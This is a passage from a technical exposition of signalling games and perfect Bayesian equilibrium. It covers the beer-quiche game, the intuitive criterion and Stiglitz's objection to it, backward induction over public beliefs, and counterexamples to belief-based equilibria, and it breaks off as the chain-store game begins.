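If both types drink beer, the belief after beer stays at 0.9 and the uninformed player does not fight. The strong type gets 3, the most it can get. The weak type gets 2 and would get 3 − 2*q* from quiche, so it stays with beer if *q* is at least 1/2. Neither type eats quiche, so Bayes' rule does not restrict the belief after it. If that belief is below 1/2, the uninformed player fights for certain. If it is exactly 1/2, the player is indifferent and can choose any *q* of at least 1/2. Both types drinking beer is therefore an equilibrium outcome.

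Both types eating quiche is also an equilibrium. There is no fight after quiche, so the weak type gets 3 and the strong type gets 2. The strong type would get 3 − 2*b* from beer, so it stays with quiche if *b* is at least 1/2. A belief of at most 1/2 after beer, now the unused breakfast, is again enough to support this.

The third guess fails. The belief after beer would be 0.9 if the weak type always drank beer and higher if it sometimes ate quiche, so no fight would follow beer. Quiche would reveal the weak type and always lead to a fight. The weak type would get 2 from beer and 1 from quiche, so it would not mix.

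### A prior of 0.4

Pooling now fails on either breakfast. If both types chose the same one, the uninformed player's belief after seeing it would be 0.4, and the uninformed player would fight. The type not choosing its favourite would get 0, but could get at least 1 by switching to its favourite, whatever the uninformed player believed after the switch.

That leaves the guess in which the strong type drinks beer and the weak type drinks it with some probability *x* strictly between 0 and 1. Only the weak type eats quiche, so a fight always follows quiche (*q* = 1). The weak type gets 1 from quiche and 2 − 2*b* from beer. It mixes only if these payoffs are equal, which gives *b* = 1/2.

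The uninformed player must therefore fight half the time after beer, and it is willing to do so only if it believes the opponent is strong with probability exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule, this belief is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6*x*), where *x* is the probability that the weak type imitates the strong one by choosing beer. Setting this equal to 1/2 gives 0.6*x* = 0.4, so *x* = 2/3.

The strong type gets 3 − 2 × 1/2 = 2 from beer and would get 0 from quiche, so it has no reason to switch. Both breakfasts occur with positive probability, so there is no unused move and step 5 requires nothing. This is the only equilibrium at a prior of 0.4.

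Beer appears with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8 and gives the uninformed player an expected payoff of 1/2. Quiche appears with probability 0.2 and gives that player 1. The uninformed player's average payoff is 0.6, the same as from fighting without looking at the breakfast. Only the strong type gains from the signal, because if nobody could see the breakfast, it would always have to fight and would get 1 instead of 2.

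### Whose indifference sets which probability

Each player's mixing probability has to keep the other player indifferent, so the equation for *b* contains only the weak type's payoffs, and the equation for *x* contains only the uninformed player's payoffs and the prior. If the weak type drank beer more than 2/3 of the time, the belief after beer would fall below 1/2, the uninformed player would always fight, and the weak type would do better with quiche. If it drank beer less often, the belief would rise above 1/2, the uninformed player would never fight after beer, and the weak type would do better by always drinking it.

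As a result, if avoiding a fight becomes worth 4 instead of 2 to the informed player, the weak type's probability of imitating, *x*, surprisingly stays at 2/3. Instead, *b* rises to 3/4, which equates the weak type's payoffs of 4 × (1 − *b*) from beer and 1 from quiche. If only the uninformed player's payoff from fighting a weak opponent changes, from 1 to 2, its cut-off moves from 1/2 to 2/3 and *x* falls to 1/3, while *b* remains at 1/2.

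Bluffing in poker follows the same rule. The lecture notes *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* solve a game played with an ace, a king and a queen. Each player is dealt one card, then the first player bets or folds, and the second calls or folds after a bet. Folding costs 1, and after a call the higher card wins 2 from the other player. In equilibrium, the first player always bets with an ace and bluffs with a queen a third of the time. If the second player holds the king and sees a bet, the first player has an ace with probability 3/4 and a queen with probability 1/4. The expected payoff from calling is 3/4 × (−2) + 1/4 × 2 = −1, the same as from folding.

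### Why several equilibria survive

At a prior of 0.9, both pooling outcomes survive because, as in the no-entry equilibrium of the market game, the uninformed player can interpret unfavorably any move that nobody makes in equilibrium. Kreps and Sobel describe this as a receiver who "threatens with beliefs".

As in the market game, infinitely many beliefs support each outcome, but there are only two outcomes. Manea, in lecture slides from 2016, states the general result that a finite game has finitely many sequential equilibrium outcomes for almost all payoffs. This can fail when a player has a continuum of moves, as in the model that Michael Spence proposed in the 1970s. A worker has a productivity of 1 or 2, and firms see only the worker's education. An amount *m* of education costs the worker *m* divided by productivity, and competing firms pay the productivity they expect. In a separating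 equilibrium, the low type takes no education and earns 1. The high type must take at least 1 unit to keep the low type from copying it, and at most 2 units, because beyond that it would do better to take none and earn 1. Every amount from 1 to 2 is possible, given suitable beliefs.

### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps used the beer-quiche game to motivate a further restriction on beliefs, the intuitive criterion. It applies to moves that no type makes in a given equilibrium. After such a move, the uninformed player must assign probability zero to every type that would do worse with the move than in the equilibrium, even under the most favourable reply. The equilibrium fails the criterion if some remaining type would do better with the move than in the equilibrium, whichever of the allowed beliefs the uninformed player held.

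The replies in the first step must be optimal for some belief. Otherwise, as Manea points out, giving the uninformed player the option to hand over a million dollars would make every deviation look profitable, even though that player would never choose it.

In the quiche equilibrium at 0.9, the weak type gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, so the first step rules out the weak type as a beer drinker. The strong type gets 2 and could get 3 from beer. Since the uninformed player must then conclude that anyone who drinks beer is strong, that player does not fight. The strong type therefore switches to beer, and the quiche equilibrium fails.

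The beer equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion. The strong type already gets 3 and could get at most 2 from quiche, so only the weak type could gain by switching. The uninformed player therefore believes a quiche eater is weak and fights, which leaves the weak type with 1 instead of 2. Without the criterion, the probability that a quiche eater is strong could be anything up to 1/2, but the criterion requires it to be 0. At a prior of 0.4, the criterion restricts nothing because both breakfasts occur in equilibrium.

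*Refinements of Sequential Equilibrium* (Ray, 2006) explains that sequential equilibrium treats an unexpected move as a meaningless slip, whereas the intuitive criterion treats it as deliberate if any type could have had a reason for it. Cho and Kreps illustrated this with an imaginary speech in which the beer drinker points out that a weak type would gain nothing by drinking beer.

The criterion is still commonly used. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) applies it to borrowers who differ in how reliably they keep their promises, and finds that it leaves only equilibria in which every type offers the same interest rate. With three or more types, however, the criterion often rules out few equilibria, so theorists use stricter criteria. The most common is D1, which requires the uninformed player to attribute an unexpected move to the types with the most to gain from it (Sobel 2007,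 *Signaling Games*).

### Stiglitz's objection

Joseph Stiglitz objected that the reasoning stops too early. Cho and Kreps discussed the objection in their paper and conceded that the criterion "is not completely intuitive". If the strong type is expected to leave the quiche equilibrium for beer, then whoever still eats quiche must be weak. The uninformed player should therefore fight after quiche, so the weak type should also switch to beer. But then beer does not prove strength, contrary to what the criterion assumed.

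The objection does not change the result in this game. Once both types have switched, the belief after beer is 0.9, so no fight follows and the strong type still gets 3 instead of 2.

The intuitive criterion is harder to satisfy in Spence's model, as *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) shows. Let the probability of the low type be 0.1. In one equilibrium, neither type takes any education and both earn 1.9. The intuitive criterion rejects this equilibrium because a high type would deviate by taking 0.15 units of education. A low type could get at most 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 from that choice, less than 1.9, so the firm must conclude that the worker is a high type and pay 2. The high type then gets 2 − 0.075 = 1.925.

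High types lose their reason to deviate when the argument is carried further. If high types take 0.15 units of education, a worker with no education must be a low type and earns 1, so low types will take 0.15 units too. Firms then pay 1.9 at that level, and a high type ends up with 1.825, less than it had at the start.

The criterion selects the separating equilibrium with the least education. High types take 1 unit and get 1.5, and low types get 1, so both are worse off than under pooling. The selection is the same however rare low types are, but if there are none, high types get 2. Kreps and Sobel call this jump in payoff from 1.5 to 2 perhaps the least appealing feature of such results.

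One response is to compare whole equilibria instead of restricting beliefs within one. *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1993) proposed the undefeated equilibrium. Under this refinement, the uninformed player reads an unexpected move as an attempt to shift to another equilibrium that the types making the move prefer. It keeps the pooling equilibrium in Spence's model when low types are rare, but it does not choose between the beer and quiche equilibria. Zeng's criterion selects the beer equilibrium. In Spence's model, it selects pooling if the probability of a low type is at most 1/2 and separation otherwise.

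### Replies to the objection

Defenders of the criterion have looked for a justification that does not rely on speeches. Kreps and Sobel cite a theorem that, in finite signalling games with almost any payoffs, an equilibrium that fails the criterion is not strategically stable. Roughly, a stable outcome must survive every pattern of small mistakes. Suppose that in the quiche equilibrium the strong type drinks beer by mistake far more often than the weak type does. The belief that a beer drinker is strong is then close to 1, and the weak type, which already gets 3 from quiche, will not drink beer on purpose and lower it. The opponent therefore does not fight after beer, so the strong type switches to beer and the quiche equilibrium does not survive these mistakes.

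The beer outcome passes the corresponding test. If the strong type eats quiche by mistake with a small probability ε, and the weak type makes hardly any mistakes, the weak type can eat quiche on purpose with probability 9ε. The belief after quiche is then 0.9ε ÷ (0.9ε + 0.1 × 9ε) = 1/2. The uninformed player then fights half the time, which makes the weak type indifferent between beer and quiche, and both types still almost always drink beer. The theorem gives the criterion a firmer basis but does not make the jump in Spence's model more plausible.

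Other replies replace the imaginary speech with a learning process that explains how players interpret unexpected moves. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, derive an equilibrium concept from a model of learning and prove that all equilibria of this kind satisfy the intuitive criterion. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, slides on signalling games, argues that Stiglitz's objection does not apply to such models, because inexperienced players try every move while they learn and the uninformed players see who makes each one.

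Wolitzky also presents a model by Tommaso Denti in which the uninformed player must pay a small cost to find out what the other player had for breakfast. If nobody drank beer, paying to detect it would be a waste, so the uninformed player could not credibly threaten to fight beer drinkers. The strong type therefore always drinks beer. The weak type usually does too, eating quiche just often enough to make paying to find out worthwhile. The probability of quiche goes to zero as the cost does.

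*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) reaches a similar result with players who need not know each other's payoffs. In its simulated long-run dynamics, pooling on beer is the most common state in populations above 20, and pooling on quiche is rare at every population size.

Experimental evidence is less favourable to the intuitive criterion. Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, ran experiments in which a firm knows something that an outside investor does not. The intuitive criterion predicted choices poorly, and the undefeated equilibrium predicted them better. The case for the criterion is thus strongest in games like beer and quiche, where the deviating type still gains after every other type has reacted, and weak where a rare bad type would force everyone else into costly signals.

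### Payoffs as a function of the belief

If the beer-quiche game were the last stage of a longer game, the prior of 0.9 or 0.4 would be the public belief produced by the earlier rounds. Solving an earlier round requires the value of the rest of the game at every belief that round could produce, and the solutions above supply this. For a belief *p* between 0 and 1/2, the same algebra as at 0.4 gives *x* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) and *b* = 1/2.

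| Belief *p* at the start | Equilibrium | Strong type | Weak type | Uninformed player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1/2 | Semi-separating | 2 | 1 | 1 − *p* |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both drink beer | 3 | 2 | *p* |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both eat quiche | 2 | 3 | *p* |

The uninformed player's payoff is continuous in the belief, with a kink at 1/2, but the informed player's payoff jumps there. If the players coordinate on beer whenever they can, both types gain one point as the belief passes 1/2. An earlier move that raises the belief from 0.49 to 0.51 is therefore worth one point to the informed player, the same as eating their favourite breakfast.

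At the jump, where the belief is exactly 1/2, if both types drink beer, the uninformed player may fight with any probability from 0 to 1/2, so the strong type's payoff can be anything from 2 to 3. These intermediate values matter because equilibrium play often leads to exactly this belief. At a prior of 0.4, for example, the belief after beer is 1/2, and the equilibrium requires the uninformed player to fight half the time. An analyst who recorded a single reply at 1/2, either always fighting or never fighting, would find no equilibrium at that prior. Working backwards through many rounds therefore requires keeping a set of possible payoffs for each belief, or a rule for choosing among them that still allows mixing at the jumps.

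## Backward induction over every possible belief

The table of payoffs for beer and quiche covers every belief that could hold at the start. In longer games, a similar table removes the circular dependence between strategies and beliefs. In a game of ten rounds, an analyst can first solve round 10 for every belief the players might hold there. This gives the values needed to solve round 9 for every belief, and so on back to round 1. The belief in round 1 is the prior, and the analyst then works forwards from it to find the strategies and beliefs at each history.

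The method uses belief-based strategies, in which a player's move depends only on the round, the public belief *p* and the player's own type, if it has one.

### The backward pass

Suppose the informed player has a fixed type *k*. In each round, it chooses a move *i* while the uninformed player chooses a move *j*, and then both see both moves. A round in which only one player moves is the special case where the other has a single option. Each player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs over all rounds. The uninformed player sees its payoffs only at the end, because they might reveal the type.

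Let τ(*j*) be the probability that the uninformed player plays *j*. In one round, the informed player earns *u*(*k*, *i*, *j*) and the uninformed player earns *w*(*k*, *i*, *j*). If the public belief at the start of round *t* is *p*, the continuation value is *V*(*t*, *p*, *k*) for an informed player of type *k* and *W*(*t*, *p*) for the uninformed player. Neither player earns anything after round *T*, so *V*(*T* + 1, *p*, *k*) and *W*(*T* + 1, *p*) are zero for every *p* and *k*.

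After the move *i*, Bayes' rule updates the belief *p* to *F*(*p*, σ, *i*), using the same formula as in the market game.

For each round, starting with the last, and for each belief *p*, the analyst looks for a σ and a τ that meet two conditions:

1. For every type *k*, each move *i* that σ uses maximises the sum over *j* of τ(*j*) × *u*(*k*, *i*, *j*), plus *V*(*t* + 1, *F*(*p*, σ, *i*), *k*).
2. Each move *j* that τ uses maximises the sum over *k* and *i* of *p*(*k*) × σ(*i* | *k*) × [*w*(*k*, *i*, *j*) + *W*(*t* + 1, *F*(*p*, σ, *i*))].

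A pair that meets both is a stage fixed point. The analyst records its payoffs as *V*(*t*, *p*, *k*) and *W*(*t*, *p*), then moves back one round.

The uninformed player's move *j* changes neither the type nor the belief, and later moves depend only on these. The term with *W* is therefore the same for every *j*, so the condition on the uninformed player reduces to maximising its current payoff. The informed player must also consider later payoffs.

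Beer and quiche fits this scheme with *T* = 2. In round 1, the informed player chooses a breakfast and earns 1 if it is the one they prefer. In round 2, the uninformed player decides whether to fight, and the informed player earns 2 if there is no fight. So *V*(2, *p*, *k*) is 0 for beliefs below 1/2 and 2 for beliefs above 1/2. At exactly 1/2 it can be any value from 0 to 2, depending on how often the uninformed player fights.

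For round 1 and *p* = 0.4, the solution from the last section is a stage fixed point. In it, the weak type drinks beer with probability 2/3, so the belief after beer is 1/2. If the uninformed player fights half the time at that belief, then *V*(2, 1/2, *k*) = 1. The weak type then gets 0 + 1 from beer and 1 + 0 from quiche, so it is willing to mix.

### The forward pass

The backward pass produces a table of moves for every round, belief and type. To get an equilibrium for a particular prior, the analyst looks up the moves for round 1 at that prior, computes the new belief after each possible *i*, looks up the moves for round 2 at each of those beliefs, and continues to round *T*. This gives a strategy and a belief for every public history, including those that play never reaches.

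The same table works for every prior. If the prior in the breakfast game changes from 0.4 to 0.3, the analyst only has to repeat the forward pass.

### Why each step is a fixed point

The mixed move σ appears twice in the informed player's condition, once as the player's choice and once as what determines how the opponent interprets each move. A type considering a deviation must take that interpretation as given. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015) stress in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* that this makes the step a fixed-point problem rather than a maximisation.

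The difference matters at the prior of 0.4. Suppose the weak type considers drinking beer every time instead of 2/3 of the time. The opponent sees only the breakfast, not the probability of choosing it, so beer still leads to a belief of 1/2 and a fight half the time. The weak type's expected payoff is 1 under both strategies.

Now suppose the analyst let the belief respond to the deviation and maximised over the weak type's probability of drinking beer. Lowering that probability from 2/3 to 0.66 would raise the belief after beer to just above 1/2. The opponent would no longer fight beer drinkers, and the weak type would get 0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 1 = 1.66 instead of 1. But this plan is not credible, because the weak type would drink beer every time once beer prevents a fight.

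The maximisation solves a different game, in which the informed player can publicly commit to its probabilities. *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* (2024) studies similar games, in which a principal commits in each round to an experiment that informs a receiver. With this commitment, the public belief does not depend on anyone's hidden strategy, and the backward recursion always has a solution.

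### Why the result is an equilibrium

Once the opponent's strategy and the update rule *F* are fixed, each type of the informed player faces a one-person decision problem. The state in round *t* is the belief *p* together with *k*, and each move *i* gives an immediate payoff and changes *p* in a known way.

The stage conditions ensure that no player gains by changing its move in a single round. By the one-shot deviation principle, no player then gains by deviating over several rounds, even with a plan that depends on the entire history. The equilibrium therefore holds without restricting players to simple strategies.

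The principle holds because the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies and only the informed player's moves can change *p*, as Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions require. The informed player knows *k* and only has to predict the opponent's belief, which depends on the moves the opponent has seen and not on how the informed player chose them. The result is therefore a PBE in Fudenberg and Tirole's sense.

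Vasal and colleagues also prove the converse, that the recursion yields every PBE in belief-based strategies that uses the same update rule. Such an equilibrium needs a stage fixed point only at beliefs that some history leads to. The backward pass solves for one at every belief because the analyst does not yet know which beliefs can be reached.

### Types on both sides, and types that change

If both players have private types and chance draws them independently, the public belief becomes a pair of distributions, one for each player's type. Each player's moves are evidence only about that player's type, so the analyst can update the two distributions separately. Each player's condition has the same form as the informed player's condition above, but with an average over the opponent's types.

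Solving a single stage takes more work. If each player has two types and two moves, there are four unknown probabilities, and each is 0, 1 or something in between. Vasal and colleagues therefore divide the problem into 81 cases. In 16 of them nobody mixes, so the analyst only has to check that no type wants to switch. The same method gave nine guesses for beer and quiche.

Types may also change between rounds, with probabilities that depend on the current type and the moves. The analyst then updates the belief in two steps, first applying Bayes' rule to the move and then applying the probabilities of a type change.

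Ouyang and colleagues work through a game of this kind with two devices that share a radio channel. A device's type is whether it has a data packet waiting. In each round a new packet arrives at each device with probability 1/2, and if the device still has a packet waiting, the new one is lost, with a penalty of 2. A packet gets through, and earns both devices 1, only if exactly one device transmits. Suppose a device has a packet with probability 1/2 and would transmit a waiting packet half the time. If it stays silent, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that it had a packet to 1/3. Since a new packet may then arrive, the probability that it has one in the next round is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

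In the last round of their solution, both devices transmit any waiting packet if each has a packet with probability below 2/3. If only one device is above 2/3, that device transmits and the other waits. When the second device has a packet with probability 1/2, the first device's continuation value from having a packet jumps from 0 to 1 as the belief that it has one passes 2/3. Such jumps also occurred in beer and quiche, and they are the main obstacle to proving that the recursion works in general.

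### Who built the recursion

Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues solved the case without signalling in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012). They assumed that the public belief does not depend on the players' strategies. This holds, for example, if the players share all their observations and moves after a delay of one round, but not if the delay is longer. It also holds if each player's private situation is drawn afresh every round with probabilities that depend only on public facts. Under this assumption the update contains no σ, so each step is an ordinary one-round game with private information and always has an equilibrium.

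Ouyang and colleagues allow beliefs to depend on strategies, and their model includes public events and noisy public signals about the types. In their method, the analyst also solves for the update rule in each round, which leaves some freedom after moves of probability zero. Vasal and colleagues fix the rule for such moves in advance, and they give both the converse and an infinite-horizon version. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, derive that version from a finite game with a final payoff that depends on the last belief. With a final payoff *G*, the backward pass starts from *G* instead of zero and is otherwise unchanged.

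Later work relaxed the assumption that the players see each other's moves. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) replaces the players' histories with summaries sufficient for their decisions. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2023), in *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions*, extend the recursion to moves that the opponent cannot observe, but warn that equilibria of this form may not exist.

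### Sharing the cost of a public good

Vasal and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with two players who decide in each of two rounds whether to contribute to a public good. In each round, both players earn 1 if at least one contributes. Contributing costs a player 0.2 or 1.2, and only that player knows which. Each player's cost is high with probability 0.1, independently of the other's, and stays the same in both rounds.

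In round 2, a high-cost player never contributes, because that would bring at most 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. A low-cost player gets 0.8 from contributing and otherwise gets the probability that the other player contributes. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the beliefs that player 1 and player 2 have high costs. Several solutions exist for some beliefs, and the authors choose this one:

| Beliefs at the start of round 2 | Low-cost player 1 contributes | Low-cost player 2 contributes |
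|---|---|---|
| *p*₁ and *p*₂ both below 0.2 | with probability 0.8 ÷ (1 − *p*₁) | with probability 0.8 ÷ (1 − *p*₂) |
| *p*₁ below 0.2, *p*₂ above | always | never |
| *p*₁ above 0.2, *p*₂ below | never | always |
| *p*₁ and *p*₂ both above 0.2 | always | always |

A player therefore benefits from seeming to have a high cost, because the other will then contribute. With these continuation values, the recursion gives an equilibrium in which player 1 never contributes in round 1 and player 2 contributes if its cost is low. Player 2's move reveals its type, while *p*₁ stays at 0.1.

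In equilibrium, a low-cost player 2 contributes in round 1 because this earns it 1.6 over the two rounds, compared with 0.9 if it does not contribute. Contributing earns 0.8 in round 1 and, since *p*₂ then falls to 0 and both players mix, another 0.8 in round 2. Not contributing earns nothing in round 1, because player 1 does not contribute either. But it convinces player 1 that player 2's cost is high, so player 1 contributes in round 2 if its own cost is low, which is worth 0.9 to player 2.

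A low-cost player 1 that doesn't contribute in round 1 gets 0.9 in that round, because player 2 contributes with probability 0.9, and 0.8 in round 2, for a total of 1.7. If it contributed in round 1, it would get 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

The same game also has an equilibrium with the roles reversed, and one in which the players behave alike. When they behave alike, each low-cost player contributes in round 1 with probability 0.8 ÷ (0.9 × 1.2), or about 0.74. By Bayes' rule, a player who does not contribute then has a high cost with probability 0.3. This is above the threshold of 0.2, so if only one player contributed, that player must pay again in round 2. Low-cost players are indifferent between paying in round 1 and holding back to gain this advantage, since each option brings 1.6 in total.

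### Beliefs after a move of probability zero

The figure of 1.6 for player 1's deviation depends on what player 2 believes after seeing it. In that equilibrium, player 1 never contributes in round 1, so Bayes' rule does not determine player 2's belief after a contribution. Vasal and colleagues leave the belief unchanged after such a move, except to account for any change in the type, so *p*₁ stays at 0.1.

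Suppose player 2 instead took an unexpected contribution as proof of a high cost. A low-cost player 1 could then contribute in round 1 and free-ride in round 2 whenever player 2's cost was low. Its total would be 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.78, more than 1.7, so the equilibrium would break down. This belief is odd because high-cost players lose the most by contributing, but the definition of PBE permits it. According to the paper, a different rule for unexpected moves produces a different set of equilibria.

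A fixed rule for beliefs after unused actions can also leave a round with no solution. At a prior of 0.9, the beer-quiche game has only two equilibrium outcomes, both pooling, and each requires the belief after the unused breakfast to be at most 1/2. Under the no-change rule, that belief stays at 0.9, so the receiver does not fight after the unused breakfast, and the type that is not getting its favourite switches. No stage fixed point therefore exists at this prior.

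Ouyang and colleagues avoid this problem by not fixing the belief. After a move of probability zero, their definition accepts any belief that gives no weight to types that could not have occurred under any strategies. They also suggest a simple default, the belief of an observer who ignores what the moves might signal. For a fixed type, this default resets the belief to the prior. In the breakfast game it gives 0.9 and fails there as well. An analyst should therefore treat the beliefs after unused moves as unknowns to solve for. This usually gives many solutions, and refinements such as the intuitive criterion can help to choose among them.

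### Types that the players have ruled out

If a type is fixed and its probability has fallen to zero, neither Bayes' rule nor the no-change rule ever raises it again. But a general requirement that a type once ruled out must stay ruled out, too, can leave a game without a solution.

Suppose the informed player can go for a long run in public before breakfast. The strong type gains 2.5 from running, while the weak type loses 1.5. The prior probability that the player is strong is 0.9, and both types drink beer whenever the belief at breakfast that the player is strong is between 1/2 and 1, as in the equilibrium that the intuitive criterion selects. The strong type always runs, because running can reduce its later payoff by at most 2. If the weak type does not run, it reveals itself and gets 1.

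If the weak type sometimes runs, the belief after a run is at least 0.9 but below 1, so a weak runner has to drink beer. It gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and would do better to stay at home. If the weak type never runs, a run proves that the runner is strong. If the belief must then stay at 1, a weak runner can eat quiche without provoking a fight. It gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the weak type would do better to run. Both assumptions therefore lead to a contradiction unless the players coordinate on quiche after a run, which the intuitive criterion rejects.

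The problem disappears if the opponent may reconsider a type it has ruled out. When a player who has run eats quiche, the opponent may then conclude that the player is weak after all, and fight. A weak type that ran would therefore have to drink beer and would get only 0.5, so it stays at home. The strong type runs, and the game has a sensible equilibrium. Madrigal, Tan and Werlang showed in 1987 that some games have no sequential equilibrium in which ruled-out types stay ruled out.

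For the same reason, the backward pass has to compute *V*(*t*, *p*, *k*) even where *p*(*k*) is zero. A type that deviates can reach a position where its opponent assigns it probability zero, and the type needs the value of that position to decide whether to deviate.

### Equilibria that depend on more than the belief

Players using belief-based strategies cannot reward or punish past behaviour that left the belief unchanged. Consider a two-round game with no private information. In round 1, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. In round 2, the players can coordinate on an equilibrium worth 3 to each or on one worth 1 to each.

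The players can sustain cooperation by agreeing to use the good equilibrium in round 2 only if both cooperated in round 1. Cooperating then yields 3 + 3 = 6, while defecting yields 4 + 1 = 5. But there is no type to learn about, so the belief is the same after every history, and belief-based strategies must prescribe the same play in round 2 whatever happened in round 1. Both players therefore defect in round 1, and backward induction over beliefs misses the cooperative equilibrium.

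Restricting players to belief-based strategies can lose equilibria, even though Vasal and colleagues prove that these strategies can reproduce the expected payoffs of any others. Constructing the belief-based version of one player's strategy requires the other player's strategy. A deviation by one player in the original strategies therefore may not correspond to a deviation by one player alone in the new ones, and an equilibrium may stop being an equilibrium. Vasal and colleagues defend belief-based equilibria mainly for their simplicity, and say it is unclear whether these give better or worse outcomes than other equilibria.

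### Games with no belief-based equilibrium

Every finite game with perfect recall has a PBE, and Ouyang and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that at least one is always belief-based. The usual proof that an equilibrium exists requires payoffs to be continuous in the strategies. Here payoffs can jump, both because *V* jumps at some beliefs and because Bayes' rule does not apply when the probability of a move reaches zero.

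The conjecture is false. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) gives a two-round counterexample, which we can picture as a coin game. The coin starts on heads or tails with equal probability, and only Alice sees it. She either leaves it or turns it over, and Bob sees which she does but not the coin. Leaving it earns her a small bonus, say 1/6. Bob then guesses which side is showing. If he is wrong, he pays Alice 2 when the coin shows heads and 1 when it shows tails. Bob also pays the bonus, so the game is zero-sum.

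In the only equilibrium, Alice makes the coin end up heads with probability 1/3, whichever side she started with. Bob's belief in heads is therefore 1/3 whether or not she turned the coin, and he is indifferent because either answer gives him an expected loss of 2/3. He must still say tails with probability 1/2 if she turned the coin and 1/6 if she left it.

These answers keep Alice indifferent. If the coin starts on tails, turning it gives her 2 × 1/2 = 1, and leaving it gives her 1/6 + 5/6 = 1. If it starts on heads, each option gives her 1/2. Bob's answers have to differ because if he used the same probability in both cases, the bonus would make Alice prefer leaving the coin as it is from at least one starting position. But a belief-based strategy must prescribe the same answer in both cases because the belief is the same. So this game has no belief-based equilibrium.

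In the coin game, Alice's move changes her type, but existence can also fail when the type is fixed. Suppose a thief has tools that open the safe in room 1 or the safe in room 2, with equal probability, and only the thief knows which. On each of two nights, the thief tries one room while a guard leaves one room unwatched, and afterwards each learns what the other did. The thief gains 1 and the guard loses 1 whenever the thief tries the room whose safe the tools can open while it is unwatched.

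In equilibrium, the thief picks a room at random on the first night, so the guard learns nothing from the choice. On the second night, the thief goes to the right room. The guard leaves each room unwatched with probability 1/2 on the first night. On the second, it leaves the room the thief tried before unwatched with probability 1/4 and the other room with probability 3/4. A thief who tries the right room on both nights gets 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 on average, and one who tries the wrong room first gets the same, 0 + 3/4.

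Suppose the guard's second-night choice depends only on the belief. If the first attempt reveals nothing, the guard does the same after either attempt, so a thief has no reason to try the wrong room first. If thieves tend to try the right room first, the guard will watch the room tried first on the second night, and at least one type does better by trying the wrong room first. If they tend to try the wrong room first, the guard will leave the room tried first unwatched on the second night, so thieves do better by trying the right room first. None of these patterns is therefore an equilibrium. Neither are the remaining cases, in which both types always try the same room, whatever the guard believes after an unexpected move.

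Vasal (2020), in *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information*, offers a proof that a solution exists for every round and belief. The coin game fits that paper's model and is a counterexample, so the proof must contain an error. The proof considers games in which players make every move with at least a small probability, and it treats the set of belief-based strategies in these games as closed, meaning that limits of such strategies are also belief-based. The limits need not be belief-based, because two histories may lead to slightly different beliefs and very different replies, and in the limit the beliefs may coincide while the replies still differ.

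Existence is certain in the games that Nayyar and colleagues studied, where beliefs do not depend on strategies. It is also certain when no player's payoff depends on that player's own type and no move affects how types change. For these games, Ouyang and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which all types behave alike, so nobody learns anything from the moves. Vasal and colleagues prove that a stage has a solution if, at each jump, a type's advantage from one move over the other is either zero or keeps its sign nearby. Round 1 of their public goods example violates this condition but has a solution, so the condition is not necessary.

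One remedy is to keep the whole public history and discard only redundant information. Tang and colleagues show that if types change independently of each other, players can forget their own past types without losing any Nash or sequential equilibrium payoffs, as long as they remember their current type and all public events. They leave open whether some other summary that depends on the strategies, as the public belief does, could guarantee existence.

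For one informed player with a fixed type, the analyst can also repair the recursion. At each belief, the analyst records all the payoffs that some equilibrium of the remaining game gives, instead of one continuation value for each type, and lets the choice among them depend on the previous moves. At a belief of 1/2 on the second night, the guard may leave room 1 unwatched with any probability. The analyst can therefore pick 1/4 after an attempt on room 1 and 3/4 after an attempt on room 2, which restores the equilibrium. The uninformed player *j* can now influence later play, so *j* also has to look ahead.

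This version finds every equilibrium, including the one in which players cooperate for fear of punishment. It does so because the part of a PBE that follows any public history is itself a PBE of the remaining game, with the current belief as its prior. However, the analyst must compute and store a set of payoffs, instead of a few numbers, for every round and every belief.

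## A repeated game solved in full: the chain store and its entrants

In one well-known game, an analyst can do the recursion over beliefs by hand for any number of rounds. The game resembles the market game, except that the incumbent holds the private information and meets many entrants in turn. Selten published the original version in 1978, and *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) retells it. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. If one does, the chain either accommodates it or fights a price war, and everyone sees the result before the next competitor decides.

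In each town, the chain earns 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if it accommodates and 0 if it fights. The competitor earns 1 by staying out, 2 if the chain accommodates and 0 if it fights. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, rescale such payoffs so that two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe them:

| Course of play | Entrant | Weak incumbent | Strong incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
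| Entrant stays out | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | *b* | 0 | −1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | *b* − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here *a* is greater than 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1. Selten's chain store is the weak incumbent with *a* = 3/2 and *b* = 1/2. Kreps and Wilson added the strong incumbent, which likes to fight.

### The paradox

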